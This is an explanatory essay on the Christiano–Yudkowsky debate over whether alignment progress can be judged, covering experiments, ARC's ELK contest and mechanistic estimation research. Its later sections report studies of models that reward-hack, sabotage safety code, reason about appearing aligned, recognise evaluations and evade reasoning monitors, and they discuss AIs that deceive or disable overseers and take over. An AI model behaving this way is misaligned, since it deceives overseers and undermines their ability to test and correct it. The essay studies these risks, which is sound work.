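# Paul Christiano's case that ordinary research norms can evaluate alignment progress

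## The 2022 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and whether anyone can tell good work on it from bad. In June 2022, two of the field's best-known figures argued the second point in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on alignment for about two decades, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave 43 numbered points on why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) to kill everyone. Near the end, he wrote that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. Paul Christiano, who then ran a research nonprofit, replied on 19 June with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He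 accepted much of the list but rejected this claim, arguing that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures and can use "more traditional R&D methodology". He also asked for explicit arguments and for predictions that others can check.

Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on the idea of a "first critical try", the first use of an AI system so powerful that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. When a rocket explodes on the launch pad, engineers can study the wreckage and build another, but after a failure with an AI able to overpower humanity, nobody would be left to do so. Yudkowsky thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would work out which ideas succeed. But he expects them to have only one try and a deadline, because within a couple of years of the first developer, several others will also be able to build a system that could destroy the world.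 He sets a low bar for success and would accept a system that completed some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also allows that weaker systems can yield "all sorts of information" beforehand.

### The two authors

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in 2000. MIRI describes him as a founding researcher of the alignment field. By MIRI's account, the three set it up to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such a system would be a problem in itself. From 2013 to 2018 the staff concentrated on mathematical foundations. By 2020, before Yudkowsky published his list, MIRI's leaders doubted that their own research, or the field's, would produce results in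 time. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Christiano has spent much of his career at organisations that build and test AI. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's outputs to train it towards the ones they prefer. METR, which evaluates AI models, credits him with leading the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a founding paper of the method. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory. METR began as an ARC project.

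In 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for capabilities that bear on national security. The institute's successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he has been technical lead and remains an adviser. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He attends the company's own board as a non-voting observer, and at CAISI he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He has also returned to ARC, and his website lists him as its executive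 director. His committee role requires him to deal in practice with a question that was theoretical for him in 2022, whether outsiders can judge alignment work.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about the field

Most of the list is about AI systems, but its last part is about the people trying to make them safe. Point 38 contains the claim that Christiano has to answer. Yudkowsky writes that the important problems are out of reach, so the people who enter the field anyway are mostly those content to work on something easier, where they can appear to succeed, publish and get funding. He adds that the field has no "recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place". Another billion dollars, he writes, would buy mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's condensed version of the list, describes this as the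 lack of any method for determining whether the research reduces risk.

Point 38 charges that alignment researchers are stuck and that they cannot tell whether they are making progress. The first charge could be true without the second. Oncologists whose drugs fail, for example, can tell from the number of patients who die. The second charge is more serious, because the usual remedies of more money and more people help a field only if somebody can direct them towards the work that is going well.

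Yudkowsky applies this to talent in point 40, where he expects little from paying celebrated scientists $5 million each to switch fields. They made their names in fields where feedback is quick and everyone can see which results are right, and he thinks they might do worse without those conditions. They probably would not know where the real difficulties lie, and could not tell good work from bad. Neither could the funders, unless Yudkowsky evaluated everything for them, which he says he lacks the stamina to do. He makes a partial exception for very able people, especially in their twenties, who are interested and have done the reading. He also sees slightly more hope in promising large sums in advance and paying them afterwards to whoever produces good work, though this would still require someone who can judge the work, and point 40 names only Yudkowsky.

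In point 39, Yudkowsky writes that he worked out the dangers with "the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into seeing them. He says he cannot explain this ability or teach it, so he does not know how to train someone to replace him as a judge of alignment work. He suspects the ability is related to "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail and looking for how. Point 41 treats the ability to write such a list of dangers unprompted as the mark of a core alignment researcher.

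In points 42 and 43, Yudkowsky writes that a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan several decades ago, whereas every candidate plan in this world fails as soon as he points out its flaws. In the surviving world, key people look for flaws in their own proposals instead of leaving that to critics, and half of the people who went into string theory here have gone into alignment instead. When someone there raises a lethal problem that might appear later, colleagues answer with a solution or a reason the problem should not arise. In this world, he complains, they shrug and say they will have to wait for experimental evidence. Christiano, by contrast, sees experimental evidence as a large part of the answer.

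### Christiano's reply and its concessions

Christiano wrote in what he called "the same rambling style". He listed 19 agreements, then 27 disagreements labeled "mostly stated without argument", and then briefly assessed how Yudkowsky reasons. The lack of argument limits the post's value as evidence. Many of the disagreements are a few sentences of opinion from an experienced researcher, and readers who want the supporting arguments have to look elsewhere.

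Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on substantial points. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no current plan for alignment is especially likely to work without a lot of iteration. Three of their agreements directly weaken the case for judging alignment as people judge other research.

Christiano's Agreement 4 describes the field's output in terms close to Yudkowsky's point 38. Christiano writes that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties and will not much reduce the risk of catastrophe, partly because people drift to whatever is tractable and are not picky about what it helps with. He adds that relatively few researchers work effectively on the problems that matter most. But judging projects this way already requires recognizing whether they make progress, and Christiano does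 not suggest that he needs a rare gift to do so.

Christiano concedes more in agreement 9. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and they settle disagreements about method slowly, once the failures become impossible to ignore. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the failures that would settle this disagreement may come too late. He concludes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. One commenter under the post doubted this, pointing out that nobody could run a power grid on an AI that kept doing unsafe things, so commercial use might expose some alignment problems early. That seems right for failures that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has the power to do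 otherwise.

In agreement 19, Christiano notes that researchers in other fields often pick problems because they look tractable or lie just barely out of reach, and choose benchmarks on which they can make progress. People work on alignment because it matters, and there is "no one ensuring that the game is 'fair'", or that the problem has a solution at all. Alignment researchers could therefore follow every good norm and reliably find that nothing works. This difference in how problems are chosen weakens any appeal to the record of other sciences, whose methods succeed partly because scientists choose problems that suit them.

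### The argument in three premises

Christiano's case has three premises, which he never presents as a single argument. They are scattered through his disagreements with Yudkowsky, among remarks on nanotechnology and natural selection.

In disagreement 1, Christiano argues that researchers can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical try. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on that try, but accuses him of conflating this with the claim that they can learn nothing beforehand. His examples of what researchers can attempt and fail at now are toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they cannot yet answer, and standards they cannot yet meet in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. In disagreement 16, he extends the argument to an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers,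 a problem he thinks people can also study in advance.

Yudkowsky's stated view is less absolute than the one Christiano rejects. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who sympathizes more with Yudkowsky, later reviewed the exchange in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky wrote that guessing a solution is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe, weaker tries first. He and Christiano disagree about how much can be learned from those early tries.

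The next premise is that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Christiano states it in disagreement 19, while disputing a different claim. Yudkowsky had written that humans could not check a "pivotal act" proposed by an AI, meaning a single huge action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since in his view verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He bases this view on practical experience in research and development but gives no example. He includes an AI's contributions to alignment research among the things people could check. If they can check those, they can presumably check a human colleague's, which is what an answer to point 38 requires.

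The last premise is that no one has shown special insight that would justify deferring to them. If Yudkowsky could see that the field's results were noise but could not explain how he knew, others might do well to take his word for it. Christiano answers, in several of the disagreements and again at the end, that such insight should produce successful predictions or arguments that others can examine. He argues that Yudkowsky is far more confident than the predictions and arguments he has offered can justify.

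The argument relies on all three premises together. Without informative experiments, reviewers would have much less to examine before a failure killed them. If people could run experiments but not recognise good work, results would accumulate without anyone knowing which mattered. And if someone had proven insight, that person's verdict might reasonably override everyone else's. Even with all three premises, the conclusion covers much of alignment research but not all of it. Christiano grants that researchers cannot clearly learn from reality "which analogies are the right ones", so a solid result in a toy model can still leave open what it implies for a far more capable system.

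Christiano argues that people can judge alignment progress. He all but denies, in agreement 4, that the field judges it well at present, and he does not claim that the danger is small. He thinks the absence of any force compelling developers to solve alignment makes the institutional problem "vastly harder", even if it changes the scientific problem much less. A company could build the system even if researchers knew exactly what remained unsolved. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he described as subjective and imprecise. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

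Christiano's estimate of the time available has also changed, which matters to the premise about experiments. Kosoy traces much of the wider quarrel to the speed of AI progress. Christiano expects gradual improvement, with each advance in wide use before the next arrives, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Early experiments are worth more if Christiano is right, because the last safe system then closely resembles the first dangerous one. In 2022, Christiano guessed in the comments under his reply that there was a 15% chance of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration driven by AI, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By September 2026 he thought that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years, and that superintelligence might follow within another six months. Even if progress is gradual, that pace would leave researchers far less time to experiment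 than he expected when he wrote the reply.

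## Whether experiments can show progress before failure becomes fatal

How much the lost time matters depends on what researchers can learn from experiments on weaker, safer systems. Engineers get only one chance to open a bridge to traffic, but they can first break as many beams as they like in a workshop. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano grants that a scientific problem is "incredibly hard" for people who cannot learn from experiments and failures. A good part of Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore depends on whether alignment researchers are in that position.

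### What researchers can test on safe systems

The three sources of feedback Christiano named in disagreement 1 work differently. With toy models of alignment failures, researchers produce a failure on purpose in a small or artificial system and test remedies. In interpretability, they can set a standard for how well they should understand a network and see how far short they fall. On open theoretical questions, a counterexample can serve the same purpose as a failed experiment.

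Christiano explained the reasoning more fully on 11 December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He argued that most alignment plans rely on assumptions that people can check early. If a plan requires researchers to understand the inside of a model, they can test whether they are able to do so with models too weak to cause a catastrophe. If it requires that a model can't tell a staged test from real use, they can check whether today's models can. He recommended looking for methods that have no particular reason to break just as systems become dangerous.

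In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that researchers could "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance. Reward hacking is getting a high score in training in a way the developers did not want, for example by tampering with the tests that a program has to pass. Christiano also expected clear measurements of whether fixes worked, and thought the results should carry over to an attempted AI coup. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. He gave a better than 50% chance that, if this problem arises at all, people could study it in the same way.

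Yudkowsky had used deception as his example against early testing. Point 13 of his list describes an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned and fool its programmers. Problems that would first appear after this deception begins may then stay hidden, and he guesses that these are around half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence. In disagreement 16, Christiano says that people can study such deception in advance. He also argues that the hidden problems barely change the overall odds, because people who fail to solve deception will die from it, and people who solve it can then study the rest. This second argument assumes that people can tell a real solution from training that has only made the AI better at deceiving them. If they can't, they will study the remaining problems in a system that is still hiding them.

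In Disagreement 13, Christiano says that Yudkowsky often objects to one particular version of a project, such as using interpretability tools in training. Christiano replies that to show the whole project will fail, Yudkowsky would have to address the versions that later researchers might choose, since they can change the details until something works. Yudkowsky readily assumes that a future AI will find some way to cause trouble, and Christiano wants him to be nearly as open-minded about what future humans might do. Christiano applies the same reasoning to MIRI's unsuccessful search for a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and considers that failure little evidence that the goal is unworkable.

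This is logically fair, but it makes progress harder to judge. If no failed version ever counted against a method, no experiment could show that the method wasn't making progress. Christiano partly answers this by saying critics should ask whether an objection will remain hard to overcome as people learn more. That takes judgement, and two competent researchers could easily disagree.

### How weak and dangerous systems might differ

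One commenter under Christiano's reply said that alignment methods may work differently on AIs that would win a fight with humanity than on AIs that would lose, and that researchers can safely study only the ones that would lose. Christiano expects fewer surprises at that boundary. In disagreement 9, he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low to high intelligence. Developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable, and can presumably keep checking it. Another commenter suggested an exception for agents that keep learning throughout deployment and so gain abilities outside the original training process.

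Alfour similarly worried that an AI with internet access might keep notes online, where interpretability tools that examine only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would miss them. Christiano answered that models change how they represent information all the time. If such changes are common, he argued, researchers can study many of them early, and anyone who expects a crucial change to happen only once should explain why it would come just as AI becomes dangerous.

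An AI that wants to take power has a reason to behave well until it can succeed, so people would see good behaviour right up to the dangerous point whether or not it planned to betray them. In her review, Kosoy describes a version of this problem in which an AI plays its assigned role almost all the time but departs from it at one critical moment, perhaps by persuading someone to release a dangerous system. Further training might correct the behaviour immediately afterwards, but by then it would be too late.

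Christiano had proposed to Alfour a way to look for this switch on a small scale. Researchers let an AI try to cheat under an overseer who corrects it, then repeat this with more capable AIs until one can incapacitate the overseer. The AI might behave well at every stage until it is capable enough, then disable the overseer without any earlier failed attempts. He thought leading AI companies would find that result compelling, but that it might not be enough. People might accept the danger but not know how to fix it, and gain only a short delay. Deceptive alignment might emerge without first appearing in the laboratory. Training by human graders might also suppress the behaviour only up to the level at which humans can catch it.

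There may also be failures that nobody thought to test for. A commenter who placed himself between Christiano and Yudkowsky argued that even perfect use of early experiments would prevent only "the really embarrassing failures". Others would still occur occasionally once AI was powerful enough to make them irrecoverable. The danger would then depend partly on how long people had to live with such systems before automated researchers solved alignment. Kosoy credits Yudkowsky with the related point that a factor overlooked by a rocket's designers is much more likely to blow up the rocket than to improve its fuel economy. This is a reason for some doubt about any system that has passed every known test.

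Kosoy mainly objects that experiments need theory. Engineers can learn about bridges by breaking beams in a workshop because they know how strength changes with size. She agrees that experiments on AI can be valuable, but thinks the theory needed to interpret them and extend their results is "sorely missing". Researchers do not know what conditions the training data and objective must meet for a network to behave well on new inputs. They also lack a good explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network go badly wrong. An alignment method that works in the laboratory could therefore fail in practice in ways that nobody predicted.

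In disagreement 8, Christiano says that questions about how models generalise are subtle and that people "mostly don't know" the answers, though he expects them to learn a lot in advance. Kosoy also expects them to learn something, but fears they won't learn enough in time. She objects mainly to the schedule, and wants developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities while researchers do more theoretical work and more experiments on existing algorithms.

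Kosoy described two camps, one that relies more on experiments and one that hopes to solve problems on paper before they appear, and called Yudkowsky typical of the second. He objected in a comment under her review, and she amended the description. He does not believe that paper solutions will work, or that people can succeed by "twiddling systems weak enough to be passively safe" and hoping the behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He wants humanity to back off and raise human intelligence before trying again. When a reader asked how enhanced people would solve the problem, he replied that they could do it however they liked, once they stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He seems more concerned about people's poor judgement of what will work than about a lack of data.

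### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Anthropic have since run something close to the reward-hacking study that Christiano had in mind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on coding tasks that they knew were open to cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half of its answers to simple questions about its goals involved reasoning about how to appear aligned.

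The team also tested remedies. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. This is good evidence for Christiano's premise, since the researchers deliberately produced a failure, measured it and found something that helped, all with a model that could not overpower anyone. But ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests while leaving it misaligned in longer tasks where it acted autonomously. A team that ran only the chat tests would have thought the training had succeeded. Concluding that the first remedy would also prevent an AI coup, as Christiano hoped such results would suggest, requires a much larger extrapolation.

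Deception has been harder to measure. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) studied "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often showed that they recognised the evaluations. When the researchers varied this awareness, models misbehaved less if they thought they were being tested than if they did not. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at spotting tests.

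So people can study deception in advance, as disagreement 16 predicted, and can even measure one way in which a model's awareness spoils the results. They still cannot be confident how a model will act when it is sure that nobody is looking. The difficulty has persisted in newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a document describing its safety tests. According to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Christiano described the same problem that month, telling an audience in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

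Faking weakens good test results more than bad ones, because a model usually has little reason to fake misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI acted on a bad result by shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

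Here testing exposed a failure before release, and OpenAI dropped a product because of it. Christiano had worried in 2022 that commercial pressure would not force developers to deal with alignment in time, so the decision is mildly encouraging about that too. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI then fixed the cause of the failure. GPT-6.2 came out within two months, and if a model has become better at recognising tests, passing them is less informative than the earlier failure.

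### Christiano's estimates of the risk

Christiano has never treated the possibility of useful experiments as a reason to expect safety. In a 2022 comment under his reply, he estimated about a 20% chance that humanity would lose control through misaligned AI, and contrasted this with 99.99%, a figure closer to Yudkowsky's outlook. He thought extinction was somewhat less likely than loss of control.

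By November 2026, Christiano sounded more alarmed. He gave that year's Hinton Lectures, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton and scheduled for 9–11 November in Toronto, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even the US president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. His estimate for the coming year is in the title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that his three-year estimate assumes AI companies take no proactive steps.

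These estimates are not directly comparable. The 2022 estimate of 20% had no time limit, while the November 2026 estimate of 50% within three years assumes that the companies do not act. That assumption may explain part of the gap between the 50% and the 15% he gave for three years when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even so, 50% within three years, on any plausible condition, is much more pessimistic than 20% over all time.

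Experiments can show researchers that their methods are inadequate without showing them what would work, and researchers may not have time to find out. Christiano described roughly this situation to Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*. He thought fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he saw a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He hoped AIs would work out the rest of the solution during the period of rapid self-improvement.

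Relying on that hope means doing some of the most important research when people will have the least time to check it. Christiano also told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the technology partway through, and the companies couldn't slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

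## How the Alignment Research Center tests theoretical work

Theorists can start before anyone has built a dangerous system, so they can do the hardest thinking before they are rushed. But they need a way to find out when they are wrong. At first, ARC's researchers proposed alignment methods and looked for plausible situations in which each one would fail. Since 2025 they have concentrated on a mathematical problem for which anyone with a computer can measure an answer's error.

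### A diamond behind a camera

ARC's first large problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. ARC set out the problem in a December 2021 report, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. Part of the AI is a "predictor", a network that forecasts what the camera will show. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, since it has to work out what is happening in the room, but its forecast shows the owners a diamond on its pedestal.

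The owners could train a second network, the "reporter", to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where they already know the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state indicates, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and the owners have no correct answers for those cases. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots, whose training may not favor true answers over answers the questioner merely believes are true.

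In 2021, Christiano described how he works on theoretical alignment problems. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might work and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The story has to be specific, but it doesn't have to be likely, and he treats it as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest in early 2022 for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It published the main families of entries with the counterexample to each, so outsiders can see how the method is applied.

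In one family of proposals, contestants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's state. A direct translator gives different answers depending on whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera, while a human simulator gives the same answer because the two situations look identical on screen. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible, then describes that situation. Its answers vary as required but don't help the owners learn whether the diamond is safe.

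A more demanding proposal was to reward useful answers. Contestants would train another AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when that AI succeeded. Random answers should help little. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, passing information to the other AI while still telling people whatever they would believe. So some contestants stripped out the wording, or asked only questions with few possible answers, and required the answers to be consistent with one another.

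ARC now needed a stronger objection. A reporter might encode information in its choice of which possible world to describe, using details that the camera leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The owners can avoid asking about the moon, but the camera also leaves open whether someone has tampered with it. The objection works only if the reporter can compute such a code efficiently, and ARC acknowledged that this was a substantial extra assumption.

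None of this required building a vault or an AI. Each proposal failed for a reason that a careful reader can check, and the next proposal had to address it. The method is weaker at showing that a proposal works. Christiano hoped for an algorithm that nobody could tell a plausible failure story about, and put the chance of finding one at 25–50%. Failing to find such a story is weaker evidence than a proof, and its strength depends on who has looked. A commenter pointed out that security proofs in cryptography have not ruled out every attack, and asked why this didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. He replied that he wasn't sure, and that working through concrete cases of such analyses going wrong might make him more pessimistic.

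### What the contest judged

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a proposal to handle every counterexample that ARC had already described. A winning entry therefore forced ARC to look for a new counterexample, even if ARC then found one. Proposals that held up until the objection about possible worlds won prizes, while those defeated by the simple code in the wording got at most an honourable mention.

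The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, and it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had not expected so many people to arrive at the same ideas. This overlap is fairly good evidence that outsiders could understand the problem and work on it, but it also suggests that the contest added less than the number of entries implies. ARC admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest,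 and warned that failing to win was little evidence of a proposal's value. ARC also wrote the question, supplied the counterexamples and judged the entries, so the contest shows that outsiders can meet ARC's standard, but not whether that standard is a good guide to alignment.

ARC's empirical work, which included testing AI models for dangerous abilities, fell to the team that became METR.

### Competing with random sampling

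ARC's later work produces numbers that could show its judges were wrong, which a contest judged by argument does not. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple alignment plan. Developers build a "catastrophe detector" that classifies a model's outputs, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to set it off as rarely as possible. To do this, they need to know how often the detector would fire, but they cannot find out by running the model on random inputs if catastrophes are very rare.

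Knowing how the system works can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. In their example, the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it just by running the model would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

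ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this hope. The principle is that for any computation with random inputs, some mechanistic estimate of the average output is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A mechanistic estimate is derived from the network's weights, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble observed ones.

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If its inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is the integral of x·e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) from zero to infinity, which is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling converges on this value slowly. The average squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and the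 standard deviation is about 0.584. With 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.058, or roughly 15% of the answer. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many samples.

Sampling is less reliable for rare events. If the unit responds only to inputs above 3, it responds about once in 740 draws, so 100 samples will include no response 87% of the time. The formula for the bell curve gives the probability directly.

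### The 2026 paper on random networks

In a network with several layers, the outputs of one layer mix together to form the inputs of the next, and the network's average outputs usually can't be calculated exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives good approximations for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. In an MLP, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The task is to estimate the average outputs of one particular network from its weights.

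Their algorithm approximates the distribution of the activations with cumulants, which it carries forward from layer to layer without running the network. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In a wide random network those departures are small, so the first few orders describe the distribution well.

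For a network of fixed depth and width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a typical error of ε. The researchers proved that, for polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² when the target error is small enough. They tested ReLU networks experimentally, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers.

In networks with a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once the researchers tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The theory implies that a wider network would restore the advantage.

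The rare-event results are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold at 3, as in the small example above, and allowed about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

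The team also tested its explanation of why the algorithm works. As networks became wider, the error fell at the rate the theory predicted. Without two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width, which the theory had also predicted. An opponent of ARC's whole approach could accept all these results, which is what people normally want from applied mathematics.

When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, training was slightly less efficient than with the ordinary method. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

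### A public contest

ARC then invited others to do better by launching the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. The challenge eventually offered more than $150,000 in prizes. Contestants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and a computing budget, and AIcrowd scores the program's estimates against a reference based on a huge number of samples. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

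The Phase 1 network was 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, four times the depth used in the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best Phase 1 entries mostly used variations of sampling. The organisers then made the Phase 2 network 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and said they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. No final results appear to be public yet.

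This does not refute the principle, because a good mechanistic method could exist even if contestants don't find it by July. But Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's current methods in deep networks. The change of network also recalls Christiano's 2022 remark about researchers who choose benchmarks they can make progress on. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would be less impressive than one in Phase 1, although 16 layers is still much deeper than the networks on which the paper reported its largest gains.

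The contest also showed that a good score doesn't always bring understanding. One participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all without a public explanation. ARC had partly anticipated this and set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improved its understanding, to be awarded at its discretion. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling and opaque code. So although a computer can calculate the error, someone at ARC still has to decide what counts as progress.

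### Whether beating sampling is progress on alignment

The obvious argument for estimating a model's behaviour from its weights is that sampling fails with models that recognise tests, which are the most worrying models for alignment. An estimate might reveal what such a model would do in a situation that testers could never stage convincingly. If ARC could make these estimates for the most advanced models, developers could train against dangerous behaviour before it ever occurred.

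On random networks, though, beating sampling is only a proxy, because a random network has no goals and isn't deceptive. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector fires would be of little use if a clever model could fool the detector, a problem that Neyman and colleagues mostly set aside. A method can also beat random sampling without any insight into the network. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, quasi-Monte Carlo methods did so by a factor of up to about 10. These methods spread test inputs more evenly than random sampling does, but they still estimate behavior on untested inputs from results on tested ones.

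ARC has tried to close this gap between the score and the aim. Its researchers conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always beat sampling, if only by a small (logarithmic) factor. If that had been true, they might have found mechanistic methods just by searching for estimators with this advantage, a purely formal property that AI systems could work on. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that the conjecture in its general form is almost certainly false. The researchers had worked for about six months and were about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

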